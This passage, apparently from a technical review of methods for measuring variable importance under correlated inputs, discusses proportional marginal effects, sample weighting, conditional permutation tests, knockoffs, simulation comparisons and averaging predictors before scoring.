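Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, build on a rule that Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, called proportional marginal effects. It also averages over orders, but with unequal weights. For a pair that is independent of the other inputs, as in the running example, the rule reduces to a simple formula:

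score of X2 = (loss from removing both) × L2 / (L2 + L3)

L2 and L3 are the refitting scores of X2 and X3. Here the loss of 3.9 splits into two equal parts of 1.95. If f does not use X3, then L3 is zero and X2 receives everything. For larger sets, let t(B) be the rise in error after removing group B and refitting. The scores follow from a recursion that starts with R(empty set) = 1:

R(B) = t(B) / [sum over i in B of 1/R(B without i)]

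score of i = R(all inputs) / R(all inputs without i)

Cho and Joseph illustrate the difference with a function of three inputs. The first has a coefficient of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.9 with the second, whose coefficient is 1. The third is independent of the other two and also has a coefficient of 1. The first input, which the function barely uses, gets 20% of the total under Shapley and one part in two million under the proportional rule.

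| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 | Total | X2 if f ignores X3 | X3 if f ignores X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting or ghost score | 1 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 1.195 | 0.0975 | 0 |
| Decorrelated importance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 4.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Shapley average | 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 4.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 4.9 | 1 | 0 |

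The proportional rule looks best in this table because its scores add up to the total and it gives an unused proxy nothing, but its scores are unstable. Confusing the running example with the function x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 raises the error by only 0.025, a difference that would be hard to detect with 100 rows. Yet the proportional scores of X2 and X3 change from 1.95 each to 3.53 and 0.39, while the Shapley scores change only to 2.06 and 1.87. A rule that separates a used variable from its proxy has to rely on the small differences between them, which are hard to estimate.

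Cho and Joseph's own proposal, PRIME, also concerns estimation. It first selects variables by adding and removing them one at a time, based on the estimated change in error, and then applies the proportional rule to those selected. This reduces the number of subsets to evaluate from 2^p for p inputs to 2^q for q selected inputs. PRIME estimates the errors by fitting small linear regressions to neighbouring rows instead of comparing the neighbours' average responses. It also subtracts the noise variance from the errors.

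PRIME was tested on a standard benchmark function with five active inputs and five added inactive proxies, each strongly related to one of the active inputs. With 100 rows and the strongest relation (a correlation of 0.9 between the underlying normal variables), PRIME usually gave the proxies scores of exactly zero. Its average relative error was 0.103, compared with 0.748 for an existing estimator of the same quantity, which also produced negative scores. Without the selection step, PRIME had an error of 0.134, so most of the improvement came from better error estimates rather than from variable selection.

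When inputs are exact copies of each other, the proportional rule on the full set of inputs would divide the credit equally among them, while PRIME may arbitrarily keep one and give it all the credit. Cho and Joseph's guarantees don't cover this case because they assume only one smallest set of sufficient variables. PRIME fits best when an analyst wants to divide the explained variance among the variables that affect the response and has enough data to tell them from their proxies.

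### Weighting the training rows

Fröhlich and colleagues leave the scoring rule alone and change the training. Their local sample weighting gives each training row the weight

w = P(x_j) / P(x_j given the other inputs)

Rows count for more when the other inputs would not predict their value of variable j. In the weighted sample, variable j is independent of the other inputs. Causal inference uses the same weights to compare treated and untreated patients who differ in other ways.

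In the running example, a row with x2 = 1.0 and x3 = 1.1 has a weight of 0.19 for X2. A row with x2 = 1.0 and x3 = 0 has a weight of 32, or 167 times as much. The unweighted average response rises by 1.95 for each unit of X2, because X3 rises with X2. The weighted average rises by 1, which is the coefficient of X2.

A few unusual rows can dominate such a sample. For two normal inputs, the variance of the weights is infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5, so more data would not solve the problem. The method therefore caps the largest weights until the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is at least a chosen fraction of the number of rows. Raising this fraction keeps more of the data and improves prediction, but removes less of the correlation.

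At every split in a random forest, the algorithm computes the weights separately for each candidate variable, using the rows at that node, and then chooses the split that reduces the weighted error by the largest proportion. A variable's importance is the total reduction from its splits. Fröhlich and colleagues also adapted the method to neural networks.

They tested the forests on the design with inputs A, B and C. The response was A + B plus noise. C had no effect on the response but had the strongest marginal association with it, because C's covariance with A + B is 1.6, compared with 1.4 for A and for B. They used 100 inputs in total, 500 or 5,000 rows, and 250 repetitions, and the cap kept the effective sample size at 25% of the rows or more. They measured how well the scores separated used from unused inputs by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation.

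| Inputs and rows | Ordinary forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|
| Three-valued inputs, 5,000 rows | 0.417 | 0.999 |
| Continuous inputs, 5,000 rows | 0.417 | 0.656 |
| Three-valued inputs, 500 rows | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Continuous inputs, 500 rows | 0.417 | 0.547 |

The area is 0.417 when C ranks first and A and B follow. The ordinary forest evidently made this mistake almost every time, even with 5,000 rows. The weighted forest corrected it with three-valued inputs and enough data, but only partly with continuous inputs. The two forests were nearly equally accurate on new data from the same distribution.

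The method does not apply to a black-box predictor that is already trained, because it requires control over the training. It is an option for someone who has not yet fitted the model and wants scores that distinguish the variables the model uses from their proxies.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

All the methods so far give each variable one number. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, split the importance into three parts. They use the refitting score of a variable in the presence of different sets of companions. Let L(z) be the fall in error when the variable joins a set z of other inputs. Three versions of L(z) define the parts:

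- Unique part: U = the smallest L(z) over all sets z.
- Redundant part: R = L(no companions) − U.
- Synergistic part: S = the largest L(z) − L(no companions).

In the running example, L for X2 is 3.80 with no companions and 0.0975 once X3 is present, so U = 0.0975, R = 3.705 and S = 0. For X1, U = 1 and R = S = 0. The decomposition therefore reports both the reduced score, U, and the size of the reduction, R.

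The off-diagonal entry of the relevance matrix for X2 and X3 is also evidence of a link, but it is only −0.093. The table compares the two measures for several pairs of inputs with variance 1.

| Function | Correlation | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Relevance entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.95 | 0.0975 | 3.705 | 0 | −0.093 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
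| x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.875 |

As the inputs become copies of each other, the redundant part grows while the relevance entry vanishes, so the decomposition is much better at finding redundant pairs. In the last row the relevance entry does better, because the overlap and the interaction cancel in the refitting scores and the decomposition makes the two inputs look unrelated. Neither measure can distinguish a difference of correlated inputs, such as x1 − x2, from a true interaction, such as x1·x2. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues count both as synergy. The main drawback of the decomposition is that it requires a refit for every set of companions it tries.

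To limit the number of refits, they add companions one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers (or raises) L the most. They stop when the change is no larger than a shuffled companion would produce. On their data sets, this gave the same results as trying every set of companions.

Their simulated test has a response with four independent pieces: a1 + b1 + c + d1·d2. The model does not see a1 or b1, only two correlates of each. The correlates of a1 have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, and those of b1 have a correlation of +0.5. For the true relation, the parts are:

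| Input | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correlate of a1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Second correlate of a1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |
| First correlate of b1 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Second correlate of b1 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 and d2, each | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The estimated decomposition showed the same pattern. The refitting score alone would give the second correlate of b1 only 0.003, although that input explains 0.09 on its own.

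They also applied the method to 4.75 million simulated particles, each either a proton or a pion, with six detector measurements. Momentum had a small unique part but a clear synergy with velocity, which makes physical sense because the two together determine a particle's mass, and protons are heavier than pions. The scattering angle was mostly redundant with velocity and momentum, so its refitting score understated how much it could predict alone. The decomposition shows which variables each one is redundant or synergistic with, so an analyst can see why a score is low before deciding whether to drop the variable.

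## How reliably do the scores find the variables that matter?

Even an irrelevant variable rarely scores exactly zero, because a fitted predictor almost always uses it a little. Before dropping variables with low scores, an analyst needs to know how large a score can arise by chance. The F threshold gives this cutoff for linear models. For other predictors, researchers have proposed significance tests and checked the scores in simulations where they know which variables matter.

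### Why an ordinary t-test fails

A t-test divides an average by its standard error and compares the ratio with a normal distribution. It looks suitable for refitting scores because each test row gives one difference between two squared errors.

Suppose the running example is instead Y = X1 + X3 + noise. X2 still has a correlation of 0.95 with X3, but it adds no information about Y once X3 is known. With 1,000 training rows, the fitted coefficient of X2 is typically about 0.1 away from zero and the coefficient of X3 shifts in the opposite direction, so a typical fit is x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.9·x3. The table gives the expected scores of X2 for this fit and for a typical fit to 100,000 rows, where the coefficient of X2 is about 0.01.

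| Score of the irrelevant X2 | 1,000 training and 1,000 test rows | 100,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting score | −0.001 | −0.00001 |
| Its standard error | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Shuffling score (rise in error) | 0.019 | 0.00019 |
| Its standard error | 0.009 | 0.00009 |

As the sample grows, a relevant variable's score settles at a fixed value while its standard error shrinks. For an irrelevant variable, the score and its standard error shrink together, and their ratio does not center on zero, although the t-test assumes it does. In this example, the refitting score for X2 stays half a standard error below zero, and the shuffling score stays two standard errors above it. A shuffling test that should flag X2 in 5% of studies would therefore flag it in nearly half, however much data the analyst collects. The refitting test is conservative in this example, but separately trained networks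 or forests also differ by chance, which can shift the score in either direction.

Conditional draws remove the shift, because a drawn value of X2 relates to X3 as the real one does. But the standard error still shrinks towards zero, so even a small bias in an estimated draw can matter. If the predictor ignores X2, as a lasso may, the score and its standard error are both zero and their ratio is undefined.

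### Conditional permutation with p-values

In 2023, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, built a test from conditional draws:

1. Fit the predictor on the training sample.
2. In the test sample, predict variable j from the other inputs with a random forest.
3. Shuffle the forest's residuals among the rows and add them back to its predictions.
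4. Run the predictor on the new values and record the rise in squared error for each row.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, average the rises within each row, and divide the overall average by its standard error.
6. Convert the ratio to a p-value with the normal distribution.

The published algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rows' scores instead of the standard error. Implemented as written, it would almost never find a significant variable, so the software presumably uses the standard error.

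Their proof that the p-values are valid requires large training and test samples and a predictor that converges quickly to the true regression function. They also prove that, for a linear predictor with a fixed training sample, the shuffling score of an irrelevant but correlated variable does not go to zero as the test sample grows.

The simulations used ten blocks of correlated normal inputs, with 100 runs per setting. Only five inputs, each from a different block, affected the response. With 300 rows and 100 inputs, shuffling and conditional permutation ranked the variables almost equally well when both used a deep neural network. But the false-positive rate of shuffling rose above the 5% target as the correlation within blocks increased to 0.8, while conditional permutation stayed at the target. In five further designs with 100 to 1,000 rows, only conditional permutation kept the false-positive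 rate at 5%.

A larger comparison, with 1,000 rows and 50 inputs, showed even more clearly that a method can rank variables well without testing them reliably. Refitting and a knockoff-based test kept their false-positive rates reliably low but had little power to detect relevant variables. The conditional forest score of Strobl and colleagues had good power, but its error rate was less consistent across designs. The two neural-network methods ranked the variables best, although one of them, the shuffling version, gave wrong p-values.

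Chamma and colleagues also predicted age from brain images and social data for 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Shuffling flagged 66 brain measurements as important, and conditional permutation did not flag 16 of them. This fits the theory, but nobody knows which of the 16 are truly irrelevant.

### One good model out of two

In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) argue that the 2023 test does not deal with the vanishing variance. They attribute the good performance of conditional scores in practice to double robustness, which means that an irrelevant variable's average rise in error tends to zero if either the predictor or the model that generates the substitute values is accurate.

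The modified example, in which X2 is irrelevant, shows how the errors combine. In each row of the table, the coefficients of X2 and X3 add up to 1.

| Fitted coefficient of X2 | Substitute for X2 | Expected rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shuffled value | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | Draw that uses a slope of 0.8 on X3 instead of 0.95 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | The same inaccurate draw | 0.000006 |
| Any | Exact draw | 0 |

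The bias of the substitution score depends on the product of the error in the predictor and the error in the substitute draws. For a linear model with normal inputs, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this bias falls as 1/n², where n is the number of training rows. The bias of the refitting score falls only as 1/n, because it is the difference between the errors of two separate fits, which do not cancel.

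The protection applies only to irrelevant variables and only to the rise in error. The ghost score, which measures the prediction change, would be 0.001 for the predictor with a coefficient of 0.1, even with a perfect ghost. This is still well below the 1% F threshold of about 0.007 for 1,000 training rows.

Double robustness holds for any method of drawing values. Like any pooled residuals, the shuffled residuals in the 2023 test are valid draws only if they are independent of the other inputs.

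Reyero Lobo and colleagues also adapt the score to estimate the same quantity as refitting. They average the predictor's outputs over several draws before measuring the error. In the original running example, X2 scores 0.195 with one draw and 0.0985 with 100 draws. Dividing each score by 1 + 1/(number of draws) gives 0.0975 in both cases. The adjustment corrects a theorem by Hooker and colleagues that treated the conditional and refitting scores as equal.

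One way to test a variable is to widen the confidence interval by a term proportional to 1/√n, so that the interval shrinks more slowly than the score of an irrelevant variable. This has been proposed for LOCO, with the constant taken from the spread of the response. The widening can hide real effects. In the original running example with 1,000 test rows, the refitting score of X2 is 0.0975 with a standard error of 0.02, almost five standard errors above zero. If the constant is the standard deviation of Y, the widened test requires a score of about 0.11, and X2 fails. An older remedy is to measure the two predictors' errors on separate halves of the test data. This raises the standard error to about 0.09, and X2 fails that test too.

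In a linear simulation with 100 inputs, 25 of them relevant, the 2025 tests kept false positives at the 5% target over 100 repetitions. The split-sample version of LOCO had low power and needed a large sample to control false positives. The adapted score with a single draw had the highest power. In a second simulation, with 50 inputs, the response was made of products of two inputs that switch with the sign of a third. The adapted score showed no bias for irrelevant inputs there, even though the model of the inputs was only a lasso.

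### Semi-knockoffs

These tests need data that the predictor was not trained on. A predictor fits its training rows too closely, so a real value would look better than a drawn one even for an irrelevant variable. *Semi-knockoffs* avoids this by comparing two drawn values, one based on the other inputs and one based on the other inputs and Y.

In the original running example, the ordinary draw for X2 is 0.95·X3 plus noise. The best prediction that also uses Y is

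0.95·X3 + 0.089·(Y − X1 − 1.95·X3)

The predictor's squared error is 1.195 with the ordinary draws and 1.000 with the draws that use Y. The difference, 0.195, equals the conditional score. If X2 were irrelevant, Y would not help predict X2 and both draws would come from the same distribution, so each would be equally likely to give the larger error in any row. A p-value can come from a sign test, which counts how often each has the larger error, or a Wilcoxon test, which also uses the sizes of the differences.

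The method can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected. For a target rate q, it selects the variables whose scores are at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

The negative scores estimate how many irrelevant variables scored high by chance. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% requires at least ten selected variables, so this rule cannot select any in the three-variable example.

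Both guarantees hold exactly in finite samples, but only if the analyst knows the two conditional means. If the means are estimated, the researchers prove that the two error distributions for an irrelevant variable become closer as the sample grows, provided the regressions are regularised and the predictor is smooth. They only conjecture that the signs stay balanced.

The simulations used 300 rows and 50 inputs and were repeated 50 times. In a linear design, Semi-knockoffs controlled its false-positive rate and found more relevant variables than a comparable test that needed a separate test sample. The split-sample version of LOCO exceeded its target false-positive rate, while the widened-interval tests were so conservative that they found few relevant variables. In a harder design, one input determined the response and an irrelevant neighbour was a noisy copy of it. Semi-knockoffs had the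 highest power in this design after averaging over five random shuffles of the residuals.

Thirion co-authored all three papers, and each one tests its own method. The 2026 paper's finding that the 2025 widening is too cautious is therefore the group's criticism of its own earlier work. The main experiments use only two real data sets, the UK Biobank example and a breast-cancer data set. Only the breast-cancer study included a variable known to be irrelevant, which the researchers had added themselves.

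### The ten-variable comparison

Testing a ranking requires choosing a true order. In the ten-variable linear design, that order depends on which quantity the score should measure. The table gives the exact values for the true function when x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. Tied variables share their average rank, and rank 10 is the most important.

| Variables | Coefficient | Rank by coefficient | Refitting score | Rank by refitting score |
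|---|---|---|---|---|
| x6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 6 | 0.017 | 2.5 |
| x7 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.021 | 4 |
| x8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.053 | 5 |
| x3, x4, x5 | 1 | 6 | 0.083 | 7 |
| x9 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.120 | 9 |
| x10 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.188 | 10 |

In 2023, Delicado and Peña simulated 50 data sets, each with 2,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows, and fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They compared LOCO, ghost variables, draws from the true conditional distribution, knockoffs and shuffling, and judged the methods against the order of importance given by refitting.

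The ghost variables and knockoffs ranked the inputs much as the true conditional draws did. They also agreed with LOCO, except perhaps for the neural network. Chance differences between separately trained networks may explain that exception, because the refitting scores of x1 and x2 are small. Shuffling ranked x1 and x2 too high. For the linear model, this reflects only a different definition of importance, because shuffling correctly reproduces the order of the coefficients. For the forest, shuffling placed x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5 in the earlier experiments by Hooker and colleagues, which is wrong by either definition.

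Ghost variables, knockoffs, true conditional draws and shuffled values took similar computing time to create, and all were much faster than LOCO. In the separate run that tried draws from an estimated conditional distribution, LOCO was much slower than ghost variables for the forest but faster for the linear model, where a refit is one more regression.

### A curved relation between inputs

Delicado and Peña placed x1 and x2 on two opposite quarters of a thin ring and kept the same linear response. In this setting, ghost variables came closer than Gaussian knockoffs to the true conditional draws. The correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.64, so a normal model leaves about 60% of the variance of x1 unexplained by x2, although x2 determines x1 almost exactly. For the true function, x1 would score roughly 0.002 with exact conditional draws, about 0.16 with knockoffs and 0.23 with shuffling.

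Shuffling ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which Delicado and Peña count against it. This ranking is partly due to differences in variance rather than dependence. The ring gives x1 and x2 a variance of 0.113, compared with 0.083 for the other inputs, so shuffling would rank them higher even in a perfectly fitted linear model.

The test also favours ghost variables because the conditional mean stays close to real data, so their main weakness of producing impossible substitute values never arises.

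### Restricted permutations on the same design

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* uses the ten-variable design to test a different way of keeping substitutes near the data. Its method converts each input to a normal scale by rank, predicts it from the others, adds shuffled residuals to the predictions and converts the result back to the original scale. The substitutes always stay within the observed range, whereas ordinary residual shuffling can produce a value of 1.05 for an input that never exceeds 1.

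The researchers generated 2,000 rows, tested on another 2,000 and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional score of x1 should be about 0.03, compared with 0.17 when the inputs are independent. Shuffling gave x1 and x2 scores near the independent value for the linear model and neural network, and above it for the forest. The restricted version gave scores close to the correct values for the linear model and the network, but its scores varied more for the forest. The forest explained 85% of the variance in new data, compared with 99% for the other two models. Knockoffs on the normal scale behaved similarly.

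The new method is exact when a Gaussian copula links the inputs, and this design generates x1 and x2 that way. The comparison therefore shows how the method performs when its main assumption holds, which it would not for the curved ring.

The paper also applies the methods to house prices in Boston, using 506 areas and 13 inputs. A linear regression with products of pairs of inputs predicted best of the three models. Shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots a score of about 220, although the variance of the response is 84. The restricted method reduced this score to 0.72, while knockoffs on the normal scale still gave 54. Extrapolation did not affect the linear models in the ten-variable experiments because they had no product terms. In the Boston data, the products made the regression far more sensitive to it than the forest, whose scores hardly changed.

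### When the coefficients are the truth

Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, had already used the ten-variable design but reached a different conclusion about knockoffs because they treated the coefficients as the true importance. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each setting and compared shuffling, a knockoff score and ordinary regression coefficients.

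For the forest, shuffling ranked x1 and x2 too high as their correlation increased. The knockoff score with a linear model ranked them correctly when their correlation was below 0.5, but lower and lower as it rose further. Liang and colleagues call this a breakdown, and prove that the correlation between an input and its knockoff is zero until ρ, the correlation between x1 and x2, reaches 0.5, and then rises as 2ρ − 1.

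The formula is correct, but a knockoff need not be uncorrelated with the original variable. If x1 and x2 are strongly correlated, a knockoff of x1 must follow x2 closely and therefore resemble x1. The drop in the score as the correlation rises is an error only if the score is meant to estimate the coefficient. If it is meant to match the conditional score, the error is that it is too high at lower correlations, since it stays as high as a shuffling score until the correlation passes 0.5.

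In a second scenario, x1 had no effect. The knockoff score was correct about this at every correlation, but shuffling with a forest ranked x1 too high once the correlation reached 0.5. Both definitions of true importance lead to the same conclusion here, since an irrelevant variable's coefficient and refitting score are both zero. Liang and colleagues did not invent any of the methods they compared.

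Another test replaced x1 and x2 with their average. The average has the same coefficient as x3 but ranked lower when the correlation was weak. A variance-based score should rank it lower in that case, because the average of two independent inputs has half the variance of one.

### How much depends on the predictor

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen apply the same scores to different predictors. Their November 2026 simulation covers 48 scenarios, which combine 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 inputs, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of inputs, and four kinds of response. Each scenario has 50 repetitions and 2,000 test rows. They compare two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) and the elastic net (a penalised linear regression).

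The study compares refitting and marginal scores with their own exact values, and it compares SAGE, a Shapley-type score computed from one fitted predictor, with the true Shapley average. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal scores, nonlinear response: share of relevant variables found | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Refitting scores, interactions only: error in relative size | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 |
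| SAGE, nonlinear response: rank correlation with the truth | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Interactions only: prediction error beyond the noise, as a share of variance | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.40–0.55 |

The foundation models predicted better and usually recovered variable importance better, but better prediction did not always mean better variable selection. In the interaction-only design with 1,000 rows, 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.9, refitting scores found 67% of the relevant variables with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, compared with an average of 75% for boosted trees. The elastic net had the lowest prediction error for the linear response, but when only interactions mattered, its refitting scores found 37% of the variables in the true function, compared with about 80% for the other predictors.

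The foundation models may have produced better marginal scores partly because the boosted trees reused settings tuned on all the inputs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also selected the same number of variables as were truly relevant in each scenario. An analyst with real data does not know that number and would need one of the significance tests to choose a cut-off. The study did not include shuffling, ghost variables or knockoffs.

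### Averaging predictors before scoring

A variable's importance score can differ greatly between two equally accurate predictors. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) ask in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* whether it is better to average the scores from several predictors or to average the predictors and compute the score from the combined one.

In the original running example, x1 + 2·x2 and x1 + 2·x3 each have a squared error of 1.1. Their average is the true function, which has an error of 1. The table gives the scores of X2, assuming a perfect refit without X2.

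| Score of X2 | x1 + 2·x2 | x1 + 2·x3 | Average of the two scores | Score of the averaged predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | −0.0025 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Conditional draw, rise in error | 0.39 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Ghost variable, prediction change | 0.39 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.0975 |
| Shuffling, rise in error | 7.8 | 0 | 3.9 | 2 |

Averaging the predictors reduces the error in the refitting score, but averaging the scores themselves does not, because each score contains the same error from its predictor. Paillard and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, averaging B predictors whose outputs have a correlation of r with one another multiplies the error in the score by r + (1 − r)/B. With ten predictors and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55.

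For conditional draws, the theory predicts little difference between the two approaches, and in this example there is none. The predictor's squared errors cancel because the same predictor runs on real and drawn rows, which have the same distribution. The argument extends to shuffling under an extra assumption about the inputs, but the cancellation fails in this example because the predictors err much more on shuffled rows than on real ones. Ghost scores also benefit from averaging the predictors, since the prediction change is quadratic in the coefficient.

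The experiments used three standard nonlinear test functions with 20 inputs, 100 random seeds, and either forests or neural networks. Averaging the predictors made refitting and SAGE scores more accurate and better at separating relevant from irrelevant inputs. The gains were largest when each predictor was trained on a different resample of the data. For conditional scores the difference was negligible. Results were similar with 100 inputs and with a tabular foundation model.

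The proofs behind some of the significance tests may not apply to large neural networks. Many proofs in this area, including that of Chamma and colleagues, require the predictor's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows. Paillard and colleagues argue that the error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d + 2)) for d inputs, which is n^(−1/22) for 20 inputs. The p-values for such networks may still be accurate in practice.

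They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 UK Biobank participants. An average of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. The refitting scores of the averaged model identified IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When the researchers instead averaged the scores of the single models, the error bars for both proteins mostly overlapped zero. Before fitting, they had kept only the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest individual linear association with body mass index, so neither ranking could have included a protein that matters only in combination with others.
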